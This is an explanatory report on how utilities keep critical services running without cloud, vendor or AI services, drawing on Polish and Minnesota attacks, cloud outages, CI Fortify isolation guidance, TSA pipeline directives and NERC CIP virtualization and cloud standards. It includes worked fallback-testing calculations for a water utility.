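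Contact failed because the attack disabled the remote terminal units, which carry readings and commands between a substation and the grid operator's control centre. Substations of this design have a main and a backup communication link, but both end at the same terminal unit, so the backup is no use if that unit fails. Some units kept restarting without ever starting fully, and others had lost their system files, so restoring remote control meant repairing or replacing equipment on site.

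In two cases the attack also shut down protection relays. Electricity can keep flowing while a relay is off, but the next short circuit could damage equipment or force a breaker farther away to clear the fault, cutting off a wider area.

CERT Polska judged that the attackers had enough access to interrupt generation at the farms, but that losing all 30 would not have threatened the stability of the national grid at the time. A senior minister said the attacks had come "very close" to causing a blackout for almost 500,000 people, according to The Record's *Poland uncovers second heat plant cyberattack that went hidden for months*. Both statements can be true, because the minister's figure matches the number of customers of one combined heat and power plant that the attackers also targeted.

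At that plant the attackers tried to erase data across the internal network. Security software of the same type as Falcon detected and blocked the attempt, and heat supplies continued. A company that deletes such software because of the July 2024 failure, as Musk said he had done, loses the protection that worked here.

A smaller heat and power plant, which supplies heat to about 50,000 people, fared worse. Its case became public only in August 2026, in CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*. The attackers switched Siemens PLCs to stop mode and set passwords that prevented staff from restarting them or changing their logic. At about 7 a.m. a steam turbine and the process water treatment system shut down, and the plant could no longer generate heat and electricity together.

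Staff began recovery at about 7:30. They reset the PLCs to factory settings and reloaded the control logic from backups, while the attackers remained active in the network until about 10:10. The outage was short, and customers did not lose heat or electricity.

The plant's fallback was those backup copies and people who knew how to load them. If the only copies had been in a supplier's cloud, the plant would have needed an outside connection to get them when it had the most reason to disconnect.

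### Cases from 2026

In April 2026, US agencies warned that attacks on internet-connected PLCs had caused disruption and financial losses at several American organizations, according to the *Energy Sector Threat Advisory* (2026) from OT-ISAC, an information-sharing group for industrial operators. The attackers, whom the agencies linked to Iran, also changed what operators saw on their screens. A false display can be more dangerous than a blank one, because an operator who sees a normal tank level has no reason to send someone to read the gauge.

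Other attacks are known to have reached only office systems, and their effects on operations varied. In February 2026 the Romanian pipeline company Conpet lost part of its corporate IT but said that its SCADA, telecommunications and oil transport were unaffected. Two months earlier, an attack on the central administrative systems of PDVSA, Venezuela's state oil company, disrupted cargo deliveries, though nobody has publicly confirmed any intrusion into its industrial controls. Tankers, like the lorries at Hubert's Dutch companies, can't leave without instructions and documents.

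Suppliers can also cause a failure without any attacker. *Lessons Learned Posted* (2026) lists two sets of lessons from operating experience that NERC published in June 2026. One concerned a SCADA failover, the switch from a main system to its standby. The other concerned a loss of telecommunications that NERC attributed to poor oversight of a contractor.

Another AWS fault in May 2026 affected only one availability zone, a group of data centres that is meant to fail separately from the others in its region. S&P Global's *Service Disruption Notification* (2026) reported no disruption to the company's energy data service. Spreading a system across zones protects against this sort of fault, but would not have been enough in October 2025, when services failed across the region.

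### Where the process stopped

The table compares what people lost in the cases with the clearest accounts.

| Event | View | Remote control | Physical process | How long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite network, 2022 | Enercon lost most of it, while grid operators had other links | Enercon lost most of it | Turbines kept running | Over 95% of turbines back after 54 days |
| CrowdStrike, US grid | No reported loss | No reported loss | Power kept flowing | One grid operator restored internal systems the same day |
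| CrowdStrike, Tesla | Blue screens on some factory devices | Unclear | Some lines stopped | At least part of a night shift |
| AWS outage, AlsoEnergy customers | Remote readings impaired | No reported loss | No reported stoppage | 53 hours |
| Polish wind and solar farms | Grid operators lost it | Grid operators lost it | Generation continued | Until repair of the substation equipment |
| Smaller Polish heat plant | Some network devices unreachable | Staff locked out of PLCs | Turbine and water treatment stopped, heat supply continued | Short, with recovery under way by 7:30 a.m. |

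Where local controllers kept their logic and continued to run it, the process usually continued without supervision. The wind turbines kept running after a satellite outage in 2022, as did the Polish wind and solar farms after devices there were physically damaged. At the Polish heat plant, the controllers stopped and so did the equipment. Deye inverters also stopped in 2024, but the supplier's own software stopped them.

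A process can also stop while its controllers are still working. Tesla's lines and PDVSA's cargoes needed instructions from other computers, such as which car to build or where to send the oil. A wind turbine needs no such instructions because it can use whatever wind arrives. To predict the effect of a cloud outage, an operator therefore needs to know what new information each machine needs and how soon, as well as where its control logic runs.

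Recovery depended on where the repair had to happen. AWS could fix its own systems and bring back hundreds of companies within a day, without any of them sending anyone out. Enercon's teams were still reconnecting wind farms after eight weeks, and CrowdStrike's customers had to repair machines one by one. Central repair is an advantage of central hosting, provided that the sites can manage until the provider has finished.

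### Gaps in the evidence

Few industrial sites yet run their control wholly from a cloud, so the 2025 outages could hardly have stopped many of them. Alrich describes only a "handful" of cloud-based grid control centres. If five such centres had all been on AWS in October 2025 and none had lost control of its equipment, that result would still be compatible with a 45% chance of failure at each one, because five independent sites with that chance would all escape about one time in twenty. Sites that share a provider tend to fail together, so the real evidence would be weaker still.

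Much of the public information also comes from parties with an interest in the result. Enercon itself said that its turbines were safe. Stolworthy and colleagues wrote their account of the CrowdStrike failure partly to recommend Cirrus, their laboratory's tool for utilities adopting cloud services, and they don't say how many utilities "few" means. EPRI warned in August 2024 that it was too early to know the full operational impact on the electric sector. Suppliers' notices, such as AlsoEnergy's, describe the supplier's own service and leave out what happened at customers' plants.

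Near misses are even harder to count. The smaller Polish heat plant was undergoing maintenance when its turbine stopped, so its managers blamed a contractor's mistake and reported the event only for information. CERT Polska looked further because it knew of the other attacks that day. Without them, the plant would probably have recorded the event as human error. The investigation took more than three months and succeeded only because one router had kept its logs after a factory reset, The Record reports.

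Operators are not legally required to report many such events. The reporting duties in NIS2, the European Union's main cyber security law, are narrower than CERT Polska's advice to report unexplained failures, according to The Record. The *Energy Sector Cyber Security Strategy* (2026), from DESNZ, NCSC, Ofgem and NESO, acknowledges that Britain's equivalent regulations cover only the most critical operators. A regulator might never hear about a cloud fault that left a small waterworks without its screens for an afternoon.

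In each of these events, most other outside services still worked. Enercon could look for another way to reach its turbines because other networks were up. CrowdStrike's customers could read the repair instructions online on a machine that had not crashed, and the Polish heat plant's staff could phone for help. None of these events tested whether an operator could manage without many of these services at once, as it would have to during the weeks or months of isolation that CISA describes.

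## How to test whether a fallback works without cloud, vendor or AI

Suppose a utility's main control path fails for 10 hours a year, and its fallback fails one time in a hundred. If the two share nothing, the utility can expect to lose both for 0.1 hours (six minutes) a year. If both also need a sign-in service that is down for 4 hours a year, the expected loss rises to 4.1 hours, 41 times as long.

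A more reliable fallback would hardly help, because even one that failed only one time in a thousand would leave the figure at 4.01 hours. Local accounts that work without the sign-in service would bring it back to 0.1 hours.

Repeating the same drill also has limits. A fallback that fails 22% of the time has about one chance in twenty of passing twelve monthly drills in a row. Showing with the same 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1% would take about 300 drills without a failure. A utility can learn more by finding the parts that the normal and fallback paths share and testing without them.

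These averages describe ordinary years. If the utility cuts its outside links for three months, or about 2,200 hours, a sign-in service it reaches over those links is unavailable the whole time, however reliable it normally is.

### What both paths tend to share

The Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* (2026), advice on disconnecting vital systems published in July with CISA, the FBI and other partners, mentions most of the services that can make a fallback fail in this way. Crowell & Moring's *CISA's "CI Fortify" Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience* (2026), a law firm's summary of the related US guidance, adds licensing servers.

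| Shared service | How its loss affects both paths | When staff are likely to notice |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-in | Nobody can open a new session | At the next login |
| Name and address services | Screens cannot find the servers, and restarted devices get no network address | Within hours, or at the next restart |
| Time source | Clocks drift apart, which can upset sign-in and confuse logs | After days or months |
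| Certificates | Programs refuse each other's connections after the expiry date | On that date |
| Licence server | Software will not start, or will not run on a replacement machine | At a restart or repair |
| Hypervisor and storage | The main server and its standby stop together | At once |
| Backups and stored configurations | Staff cannot rebuild either system | During recovery |
| Carrier links | Both control centres lose the same remote sites | At once |
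| Supplier staff, fuel and chemicals | Repairs and treatment stop | After days or weeks |

A one-hour disconnection would catch only a few of these. To find the others, the utility has to restart its servers and workstations while the outside links are down. Staff can test certificates and licences by running a copy of the SCADA server on a spare machine with its clock set three months ahead and seeing what fails, which is much easier with virtualization.

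Supplier staff are harder to replace. The Australian Signals Directorate expects operators to compete for vendors, integrators, fuel, chemicals and incident responders in a crisis, and tells them to check that their contracts include priority support. A supplier that has promised priority to many utilities may still not have enough engineers to reach them all on the same day.

The agencies also distinguish separation from isolation. Two networks are physically separate if they share no active equipment, such as switches, routers or servers. Isolation is the ability to disconnect and keep working. Many operators divide one switch into several virtual networks, which the agencies accept only as an interim step. Experts disagree about whether physical separation is better than virtual separation, according to *Keeping OT Going When IT Goes Dark* (2026), a webinar announcement from Waterfall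 Security, which sells hardware for separating networks. The dispute is mostly about keeping attackers out. For a fallback, physical separation has a clear advantage, because virtual networks on the same switch all stop if the switch fails.

### CI Fortify

CI Fortify is the most complete official test of whether an operator can manage alone. It began with the Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* (October 2025). The document recommends that operators be able to cut their vital OT off from the internet, their own office systems and all third parties for three months while still delivering critical services, and to rebuild that OT completely.

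The second ability matters because an intruder may have planted something before the disconnection that takes effect afterwards, and may also have corrupted the ordinary backups. The agency wants operators to keep tested offline copies of firmware, settings and procedures, and to store spare equipment where staff can reach it quickly. The smaller Polish heat plant did this on a modest scale when it recovered from backups.

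CISA modelled its May 2026 programme on the Australian one, Cybersecurity Dive reports. CISA's period of isolation is vaguer, at "weeks to months", but its scenario is worse because attackers already have some access to the OT network. CISA also offers to assess operators' ability to run in isolation, and the first pilot assessments had begun by the launch. Nick Andersen, the agency's acting director, said the assessments' priorities would vary by sector. A power or transport company with reduced capacity can choose which customers to serve, but water systems aren't built to do that.

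The July 2026 advice turns these goals into six steps:

1. Identify the smallest set of systems that can deliver the critical service. For the town with the water tower, that might be the wells, the treatment plant, the pumps and the tower's level sensor.
2. Identify the customers who cannot do without the service, such as a hospital or a military base, and set a target in units such as gallons a day.
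3. Group systems by how critical and how exposed they are.
4. Record every connection to the vital systems, including emergency vendor access, private clouds and links to other utilities, and choose the points at which to cut them.
5. Build the separation, which includes giving the control network its own sign-in, name and time services.
6. Write a plan for isolation and test it.

The plan should have stages, so that an operator can cut some links early without stopping its business. The agencies give the example of a fictional electricity transmission company. As a threat grows, the company first blocks remote workers from its OT, then blocks remote access from its own offices. Next it cuts all links between its office and control networks, then the less important links to other operators' control networks. Finally it isolates its vital systems completely. The company decides beforehand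 what would trigger each stage.

An operator that practises only the first two stages will probably miss its worst dependencies. It usually loses office sign-in and name services at the third stage, when it cuts the link to the network that hosts them. The agencies insist that even a graduated plan must aim at total isolation, and they recommend testing all vital systems together. If a utility isolates one pump station while the treatment plant stays connected, the test may miss something undocumented that the plant still supplies to the station.

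The agencies make an allowance for systems spread over a wide area. An operator that owns its cables can dedicate a pair of optical fibres, or one wavelength of light, to vital systems. Many water utilities have to use a phone company's network, and the agencies recommend that they use strong encryption on separate devices and treat the carrier as hostile. Encryption stops an intruder from reading or altering a command but does not keep the link up, so a utility could follow this advice fully and still lose contact with every remote site when the carrier fails. The agencies leave that problem to an emergency plan, which operators should "consider developing".

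### Cutting some links and keeping others

The secure connectivity principles that the UK's NCSC and its partners issued in January 2026 describe a more selective approach to isolation, with three strategies. A site with few internal barriers has little choice but to cut every external connection. A site with good internal controls can cut one service or supplier, such as a contractor with remote access whose systems have been breached, and keep the others. A site that sends its readings out through a data diode can leave that one-way link running and cut everything else. Some data may need to keep flowing even in a large emergency, because losing it could be dangerous or cause harm on a national scale.

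This approach suits a known problem in a known place, and it costs far less than total isolation. But it is a weak test of a fallback because the operator chooses which services to lose. In a cloud or telecommunications failure, or an emergency shutdown of AI services, somebody else's decision or fault determines which services are lost.

The principles are more useful earlier, before anyone adds a connection. The operator should first write a business case that names the senior person responsible for the risk and records whether the connection would make the plant rely on an outside service. The operator should then ask whether an office outage could shut down the process and whether staff have a tested manual procedure. The business case could also record whether the product contains an AI model and who can switch it off. The agencies present the principles as goals, not minimum requirements.

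### Objections and legal status

Crowell & Moring advises its clients that CI Fortify "is not binding regulation today", but expects it to influence regulators, insurers and courts after an incident. An operator that ignored it might then have to explain why. That gives large companies a reason to act, but probably does little to motivate a town of 1,700 people with no legal department.

Cost is the most common objection. In CSO Online's *CISA pushes critical infrastructure operators to prepare to work in isolation* (2026), Richard Forno of the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, argues that the programme needs many resources on standby and that many companies will not pay for them. Operators also connected their office and control networks partly to save money, and isolating them gives up some of that saving. The objection is weaker for local accounts and an on-site name server, which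 are cheap and remove nearly all of the lost time in the calculation above. A private radio network or a larger field crew costs far more.

James Winebrenner, who heads the network security company Elisity, doubts that most operators could list the third parties they depend on. His company sells products that help with this, but Hubert's Dutch interviews support his view, since suppliers did not always disclose which cloud they used.

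Patching is a harder problem. The Australian Signals Directorate acknowledges that isolated systems fall behind on security updates. Staff will also carry files in on USB sticks, and the computers that check those sticks for malicious code may also be out of date. The consultancy Ampyx Cyber argues in its December post *AI Attacks on OT* (2026) that control systems can't install fixes within three days anyway, so operators should concentrate on reducing their exposure to the internet. On that argument, the danger from old software is greatest when the operator reconnects, so an isolation plan needs a procedure for installing updates before reconnecting.

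Staffing may be the most serious limit. Any automated process that relies on the severed connection will probably become manual work, and the Australian Signals Directorate acknowledges in its 2025 guidance that staffing levels may keep some operators from isolating completely at first. Operators' existing plans may not help much, because many cover a single event rather than a long outage with shortages, according to *5 Steps to Prepare Critical Infrastructure for a Cyber War* (2025) by MITRE, a non-profit that runs US government research centres.

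CISA is also short of staff. Layoffs, retirements and forced relocations have hit the regional offices that will do much of the assessment work, although the agency had permission to hire 329 people. *CISA Cuts Critical Infrastructure Security Resources* (Alger, 2026) reported in September that the agency would roll back services that support critical infrastructure.

### The binding rules for US pipelines

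American pipeline companies have a legal duty that resembles part of CI Fortify. Colonial Pipeline runs the largest refined-fuel pipeline in the US. In 2021, after an attack on its office systems, the company shut down 8,850 km of pipe as a precaution, and the east coast was short of fuel for a week. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which oversees pipeline security, responded with a series of mandatory directives.

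The first outcome TSA (2022) wanted was for OT to be able to "continue to safely operate" if the company's office systems are compromised. TSA's *SD Pipeline-2021-02E* (2024) requires operators of the pipelines and liquefied gas plants that TSA has designated as critical to separate their office and control networks so that trouble in one does not disrupt the other. Operators must list every external connection to their OT and every dependency between office and control systems. They must also have measures or manual controls for isolating the control systems, and hold exercises at least once a year. TSA approves each company's plan and can inspect its firewall rules and network diagrams.

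These duties are enforceable, which CI Fortify's are not, but they cover less. The directive does not set how long a pipeline must be able to run alone. The yearly exercises have to test only two of four objectives: containing an infection, segregating infected equipment, protecting backups, and isolating office and control systems from each other. A company could apparently practise containing infections and protecting backups every year and never disconnect anything. Separate assessments must cover all of a company's measures over three years, but they need not be live tests.

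The directive defines an information technology system as one the company is responsible for operating or maintaining, which arguably excludes a supplier's cloud. The company would have to list its connection to the cloud, but its duty to keep running when "the Information Technology system is compromised" may not cover a cloud outage.

TSA replaced this version in May 2025 with one that keeps the same main headings (Dragos, *TSA Security Directive Pipeline-2021-02F*, 2025). The directives are temporary, and TSA has to keep renewing them. The permanent rule was still a proposal in June 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity* (2026).

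### What a disconnected site may still be running

CI Fortify and the pipeline directives deal with connections, so a plant could pass every test in them while a machine-learning model on site was still making decisions. Neither the Australian guidance of 2025 nor the joint advice of 2026 mentions AI as something an operator might depend on. The Australian Signals Directorate's announcement of the joint advice, *New advice to help organisations isolate their vital OT and enabling systems*, mentions advanced AI only as a technology that makes attackers more capable.

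An AI model that runs in a PLC or on a server in the building keeps running when the plant is disconnected. If the pumps rely on it, the plant can operate in isolation but has no AI-free fallback. The only way to find out whether such a fallback exists is to switch the model off while the equipment is running and see whether the ordinary logic takes over. The December 2025 guidance on AI in OT recommends having this ability but does not describe how to test it.

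Control logic written by an AI tool runs on the PLC without any model, so it counts as AI-free. A utility that only wants to survive the loss of AI services can keep using it.

Code written by an AI tool can still be a shared fault of the kind in the opening calculation. If one tool wrote the logic for both the main and the standby controller, both may contain the same mistake. If people shut down an AI system because they no longer trust it, the code it wrote would still be running in pump stations and substations, and a complete rebuild from last month's backup would load it again. An operator who wants to rule this out needs to know which programs an AI tool wrote or changed and when, and needs an older copy that people wrote or have thoroughly checked. An engineer could probably read a pump station's whole program in a day or two, but reading a refinery's would be a very large job.

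People can also depend on a model. If AI decides which alarms an operator sees, the operator may not know what the unfiltered list looks like.

The EU AI Act classifies AI used as a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity as high-risk and requires that people be able to override or stop it. It does not require the operator to keep a way of running without AI, and no other binding rule appears to require this.

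### A test for a water utility

Minnesota's water utilities had a partial test of their fallbacks in July 2026, without warning. Attackers hit the control technology of more than 30 systems over two days, Stengle and Tucker (2026) report in *Iran-style hackers shut down a Minnesota town's water plant*. In Braham, a city of about 1,700 people, they shut down the controls of the well and treatment plant, leaving the city with only the water in its tower. Staff isolated the affected system, restored a backup and restarted the plant in 90 minutes, according to a CBS News report cited in ASIS International's *OT Experts Call For More Controls*. OPB's *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front* (2026) says workers restored the flow in a couple of hours by taking manual control of the pump. Either way, the outage used little of the tower's reserve, which usually lasts two days.

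Plymouth, a city of about 80,000, found compromised PLCs at two water towers and 14 sewage pumping stations. Staff disconnected the devices from the cellular network and ran the sites manually, with no effect on water levels or quality. Communications were back by the following afternoon.

The FBI received reports from utilities in at least seven states, according to the University of Minnesota Water Resources Center's *Cyberattacks in Minnesota expose vulnerability of U.S. water systems* (2026). Some facilities elsewhere did worse, with lost pressure, flooding and boil-water notices, according to the Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI at George Mason University.

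These events lasted hours or days, and outside help was available throughout. *CISA, Partners Publish OT Isolation Guidance*, from WaterISAC, the water sector's information-sharing body, encourages utilities to prepare for longer events by mapping every connection, removing dependencies on office systems, testing a graduated plan and keeping a paper copy of it. To cover AI as well, the utility would also record for each site whether any device contains an AI model, how to switch it off, and whether an AI tool wrote any of the logic.

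The utility described earlier, with sixty unstaffed sites, eight field workers and a tower that holds 30 feet of water, runs the test in a cool month with full tanks, and a supervisor can stop it at any point. Since a water system can't easily choose which customers get water, the pass mark covers the whole town, for example at least 15 feet of water in the tower at all times.

| Stage | What staff do | What counts as a failure |
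|---|---|---|
| Suppliers gone | Block cloud services and vendor access for a week | Anyone needs a supplier to keep water flowing |
| All links gone | Cut every outside link, restart the SCADA server and a workstation, and sign in again | A server, licence or login does not come back |
| Models off | With the links still down, switch off every model on site for two days | Pumps stop, or a device has no off switch |
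| Rebuild | Load logic from an offline copy onto a spare PLC, with no assistant | The software won't open, or nobody can explain the code |
| Staffed drill | Turn SCADA off and run chosen sites by hand for 24 hours | The tower overflows or falls below 15 feet |

When a scheduling model shuts down, the PLC may keep the last start and stop levels the model chose. Staff should check that the pumps go back to starting at 24 and 20 feet and stopping at 29, not just that they are still running.

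The rebuild is the time to look for faults in AI-written logic. An engineer can feed the spare PLC a simulated water level, raise it to 26 feet and then cut the signal. In the earlier water-tower example, one program would stop the pumps and the other would overflow a real tower. The two programs behave the same while the sensor works, so both would pass a test that didn't simulate a fault.

The staffed drill tests whether the utility has enough people. Eight workers at 40 hours a week put an average of 1.9 people on duty around the clock. If each visit takes an hour, including driving, they can make about 46 visits a day. That is enough to visit 11 sites every six hours, but leaves almost no time for the other 49, which would have to run on local control. If local control fails the earlier stages of the test at more than 11 sites, the utility has too few workers for a long isolation.

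Visits every six hours may not be enough even at those 11. If a full tower holds one day's average use, the level falls 1.25 feet an hour with the pumps off. If the pumps also deliver twice the average demand, a worker who switches them on at one visit and off at the next keeps the level between 21.5 and 29 feet on an average day. On a quiet night, with half the usual demand, the water would rise from 21.5 feet to the top in about four and a half hours and overflow before the worker came back. In a hot spell, with demand at one and a half times the average, the same routine would empty the tower in less than two days. An experienced operator would anticipate both problems and change the timing. The drill should therefore last a full day and night, and whoever is on shift should run it, rather than the two people who know the system best.

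The other test conditions should match the emergency. Staff use radios, because phone networks may also fail during a long isolation. They work from paper diagrams and do not use AI assistants, including those on their own phones. Someone records each time a worker has to ask for something that would be unavailable in a real emergency.

A one-day drill can't show whether the fallback would last three months, so the utility has to work some of that out on paper. It can compare its stocks of chlorine and diesel with three months' use, and list every certificate, licence and support contract that would expire in that time. The workers' schedule above leaves no hours for repairs or sick leave.

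The results also go out of date. A firmware release that adds a model, or an engineering tool that rewrites a station's logic, can invalidate a pass in the third or fourth stage. The utility would need to repeat those stages at the affected sites after each such change, which it can do only if it knows about the change. The staffed drill depends more on people than on software, so running it once a year, with new staff taking part, is probably often enough.

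## North American grid rules on virtualization and cloud hosting

Large power companies in North America have less freedom than water utilities to decide how they run their control systems. They must follow NERC's Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards, which bind companies in the United States once FERC approves them. The standards determine whether a company may run control software on shared servers or in a cloud, an issue NERC has worked on for about ten years. They could also require the company to keep operating when the shared server or the cloud fails, but that issue is covered mostly by an older standard about backup control centres.

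### Rules written for devices in a locked room

NERC filed the first CIP standards with FERC in August 2006 and based them on a voluntary standard from 2003. *Rethinking CIP Compliance for Cloud and Emerging Technologies* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Morgan Lewis, notes that both predate the first iPhone.

Under the standards, a company first identifies the programmable electronics whose failure or misuse could affect the high-voltage grid, groups them into systems, and sorts the systems into high, medium and low impact. It then draws an electronic security perimeter, a network border with controlled crossing points, around its high- and medium-impact systems. According to Energy Central, that border must lie entirely inside a physical perimeter that the company controls. In practice this means a locked room or building.

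Rules written for whole devices are hard to apply when systems share servers. Suppose a control-room server runs two virtual machines, one for SCADA and one for maintenance records. The server is critical because it runs SCADA, but the rules don't make clear how to treat the maintenance records. If the hypervisor moves the SCADA machine to another server, a list of what each device contains becomes out of date. A company can avoid the problem by running its critical systems on dedicated servers, but it then loses some of the savings that made virtualization attractive.

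A control system hosted in a cloud also has no single locked room. Its code may run on many machines in several data centres and move between them, so the company can't find out where the system is at a given moment or who has physical access to the hardware. Folkerth (2026), in *Project 2023-09 Risk Management for Third-Party Cloud Services*, adds that rules about devices can't apply to a cloud because it is a service. In a cloud, he writes, "identity is the new perimeter", meaning that access depends on who has signed in, whichever network they are on. The control path therefore depends even more on the sign-in service.

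No CIP standard forbids the cloud. But medium- and high-impact systems have to meet more than 100 requirements and parts of requirements, and Energy Central's *What cloud risks does CIP need to address* explains that cloud providers can't supply the evidence an auditor would want for them. Energy Central also reports that auditors have begun to identify potential violations arising from cloud services during audits attended by FERC staff, including one company's use of hosted software to control who can enter its buildings.

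Companies can already store sensitive information about their control systems in the cloud and run hosted software that uses it. Storage is possible because revised standards that took effect in January 2024 focus on who can read the information and no longer on where it is stored. *BCSI in the Cloud* (Faulhefer, 2026) explains that a provider holding encrypted files without the keys has no usable access to them. Running hosted software on that information is harder because, as NERC noted in August 2024, the application has to read the information to do its job.

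The other permitted use is a low-impact control centre. The operator in the earlier example has four wind and solar sites of 400 MW each. With only three, totalling 1,200 MW, it could run its control centre in a cloud under light rules. Adding the fourth would take it past 1,500 MW and into the medium category, where its provider could not supply the evidence. The operator would then have to bring control back on site, split it up or risk a violation.

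Some operators may already have the wrong impact rating. Ampyx Cyber's *FERC 2026 CIP Audit Findings* (2026) reports that FERC staff found control of generation concentrated at affiliates and vendors, and shared control centres rated as low impact. If several owners hand control of their plants to one company and each counts only its own megawatts, the control centre may cross the threshold for a higher rating without anyone noticing.

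### What Order No. 919 changes

FERC's *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026), usually called Order No. 919, covers shared servers. NERC submitted the revised standards in July 2024, and FERC approved them on 19 March 2026. They allow companies to use virtualization but do not require it.

The eleven revised standards cover a power company's security programme: impact ratings for systems (CIP-002), security management (CIP-003), staff and training (CIP-004), network perimeters (CIP-005), physical security (CIP-006), system security (CIP-007), incident response (CIP-008), recovery plans (CIP-009), system changes (CIP-010), information protection (CIP-011) and supply chains (CIP-013). In separate orders issued at the same time, FERC approved even newer versions of CIP-002 and CIP-003.

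FERC approved 18 revised definitions and four new ones, which add virtual machines and the hardware they run on to the rules. The table paraphrases the new definitions from NERC's glossary.

| New term | What it means | In the control-room example |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual Cyber Asset | A running virtual machine that does the work of a physical computer | The SCADA machine |
| Shared Cyber Infrastructure | Hardware, with the software that divides it up, that hosts or stores systems of different impact categories | The server and hypervisor under both SCADA and the maintenance records |
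| Management Interface | The connection for setting up shared hardware, controlling a machine remotely at a level below its operating system, or configuring the network perimeter | The hypervisor's administration console |
| Cyber System | Any grouping of physical devices, virtual machines and shared infrastructure | All of the above |

The second definition applies the security rules to the hypervisor itself, although the hypervisor doesn't operate breakers. The management interface has its own definition because anyone who reaches it can copy, stop or delete every virtual machine on the server. A company therefore has to restrict access to that interface as well as to SCADA, and it can keep the maintenance records on the same hardware without treating them as part of the SCADA system.

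These rules pay much more attention to an intruder getting through the hypervisor than to the hypervisor failing. The Edison Electric Institute, the trade association of investor-owned utilities, told FERC that virtualization brings "greater resilience by reducing hardware dependency". That is true when a server breaks, but not when the hypervisor itself fails or someone enters a wrong command at the management interface.

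CIP-009 comes closest to addressing the loss of a host. It requires companies to have recovery plans for their high- and medium-impact systems, keep the backups they would need, and test the plans at least every 15 months. A tabletop drill is enough for most of the required tests. But a company could meet the standard in full and still have no control during the hours it takes to rebuild its systems. None of the other ten standards requires control to continue when the host is lost.

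The new versions become mandatory on 1 July 2028, according to ReliabilityFirst's *CMEP Monthly Update Letter August 2026* (2026). That is the start of the first calendar quarter after a 24-month period, which runs from the date FERC's order took effect, given by the Federal Register (2026) as 26 May 2026. Counting from the day FERC issued the order would give April 2028 instead. Companies that want to virtualize sooner can adopt the new versions 6, 12 or 18 months after the order took effect, so the first opportunity came on 26 November 2026.

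### The dispute over "per system capability"

Some equipment can't meet the requirements of the CIP standards. A group of Midwest utilities gave FERC two examples, satellite clocks and the panels that control door locks. Since 2008 a company with such equipment has had to apply for a "technical feasibility exception". It must justify the exception, propose substitute safeguards, explain how it will eventually stop needing them, and wait for approval. The Edison Electric Institute complained that a company has to apply again even to install one more door panel of a type that already has an exception.

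NERC proposed to let companies decide for themselves whether a system can meet a requirement. It would replace the old exception with the words "per system capability" in nine requirements and add those words to six others that had no exception. A company would have to be able to show auditors that its system could not do what was required, and it would choose an equally effective alternative. NERC's example of such a system was a "black box" device whose firmware offers few settings.

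FERC objected in September 2025 that the only exceptions anyone would know about were those an auditor happened to find. It also noted that the duty to use an alternative safeguard was in NERC's petition but not in the standards themselves. Supporters replied that the number of exceptions had been stable for years and that audits would be enough. The Edison Electric Institute, also a supporter, weakened that case by predicting more exceptions, because newer rules would require security features that devices such as protective relays don't have.

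In the final order, FERC accepted the phrase and dropped the requirement for prior approval. Instead, NERC must set clear criteria, collect a report from every company that uses the exception, and send FERC anonymized totals once a year. This is similar to a proposal from Portland General Electric, an Oregon utility, for reporting without approval. FERC wanted the criteria ready in time for the first early adopters. NERC's first annual report is due in mid-2029, a year after the standards become mandatory.

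FERC's compromise seems right, partly because a device may be "incapable" of an action when its maker simply left out the setting. A company that buys a sealed, vendor-managed appliance could then claim an exception for a limitation that another product would not have had. Companies will explain in their reports why they need each exception, so NERC should be able to see whether exceptions are concentrated among sealed products. But FERC asked for annual totals by requirement and type of equipment, which won't show which vendors' products are involved.

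### A second set of standards for the cloud

GE Vernova, which makes turbines and grid software, asked FERC to address cloud hosting in the same order. FERC declined because it was outside the scope of the case. A separate NERC drafting team, Project 2023-09, is handling cloud hosting. According to Folkerth, the team's instructions are to allow cloud use without requiring it, to change the existing standards as little as possible, and to consider risks that those standards don't cover.

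The team's first attempt failed. From January to August 2025 it tried to work the cloud into the existing standards and put whatever was left into one new standard, CIP-016. According to NERC's notes from a June meeting, members moved supply-chain security into CIP-016 and decided to rewrite those requirements around services, because the existing language was about software and hardware. By August the team had concluded that the old standards would need too many changes and that CIP-016 would be enormous.

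It then published a white paper on 18 December 2025 proposing a second set of standards alongside the first. The new standards would be numbered from 100, so CIP-102 would be the counterpart of CIP-002. Each would state an objective, and the company would explain in a system security plan how it meets that objective for a particular system. Auditors would check that the company had carried out its plan. For example, the current CIP-010 requires some companies to check for unauthorized changes every 35 days. The new objective might be to detect such changes promptly, and a company using a cloud could plan to meet it with continuous monitoring.

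For each system with no cloud component, a company could stay under the old standards or move to the new ones, for instance to avoid running two compliance programmes. Any system with a cloud component would have to follow the new standards.

Much will depend on what NERC counts as a component. For example, a SCADA server in a company's own building might check passwords through a cloud sign-in service. If NERC counts the service as a component, the company has to write a plan that covers it, and somebody may ask what happens when it fails. Otherwise, the server could stay under the old rules and its dependence on the cloud could go unexamined.

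In its January 2026 roadmap, NERC recommended raising the project's priority and described cloud hosting as a source of greater resilience, with high availability and redundancy among its advantages. It also asked that any rules meet "fundamental security objectives". Neither statement commits the team to a rule about continuing to operate without the cloud. The instruction to consider new risks leaves room for one, and the natural place for it is the planned CIP-116, which would have no counterpart in the old series.

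### Drafts, ballots and critics

In July 2026 the team posted drafts of four standards, CIP-102, CIP-103, CIP-105 and CIP-113, for informal comment. Their numbers correspond to the existing standards on sorting systems by impact, managing security, network perimeters and supply chains. The plan had changed since March, when Folkerth's list of seven new standards did not include CIP-105. Neither version includes a CIP-109, the number a counterpart to the recovery standard would take, so recovery requirements may end up in the security plans.

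The comment period closed on 21 August, according to Texas RE (2026). In March, the team had planned to ask for permission to hold a first formal ballot in September. That schedule appears to have slipped. In its guide *NERC CIP 100 Series* (2026), the training company HSI expected formal comments and voting "later in 2026", and on 25 November Faulhefer still called the series "proposed". No ballot result appears to be public. Companies have no obligations under the new series until the industry, NERC's board and FERC have all approved it.

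Most of the industry supports the approach. The white paper drew 45 sets of comments representing about 85 companies, and Folkerth describes "overwhelming agreement" on a parallel series. Supporters still worry about keeping two sets of rules indefinitely, and many want a plan for retiring the old one. Others asked for field trials before final approval and for guidance on what a risk-based plan should contain. That guidance is important for fallback because, unless an objective requires it, a company has no reason to include a cloud outage in its plan and an auditor has nothing to check.

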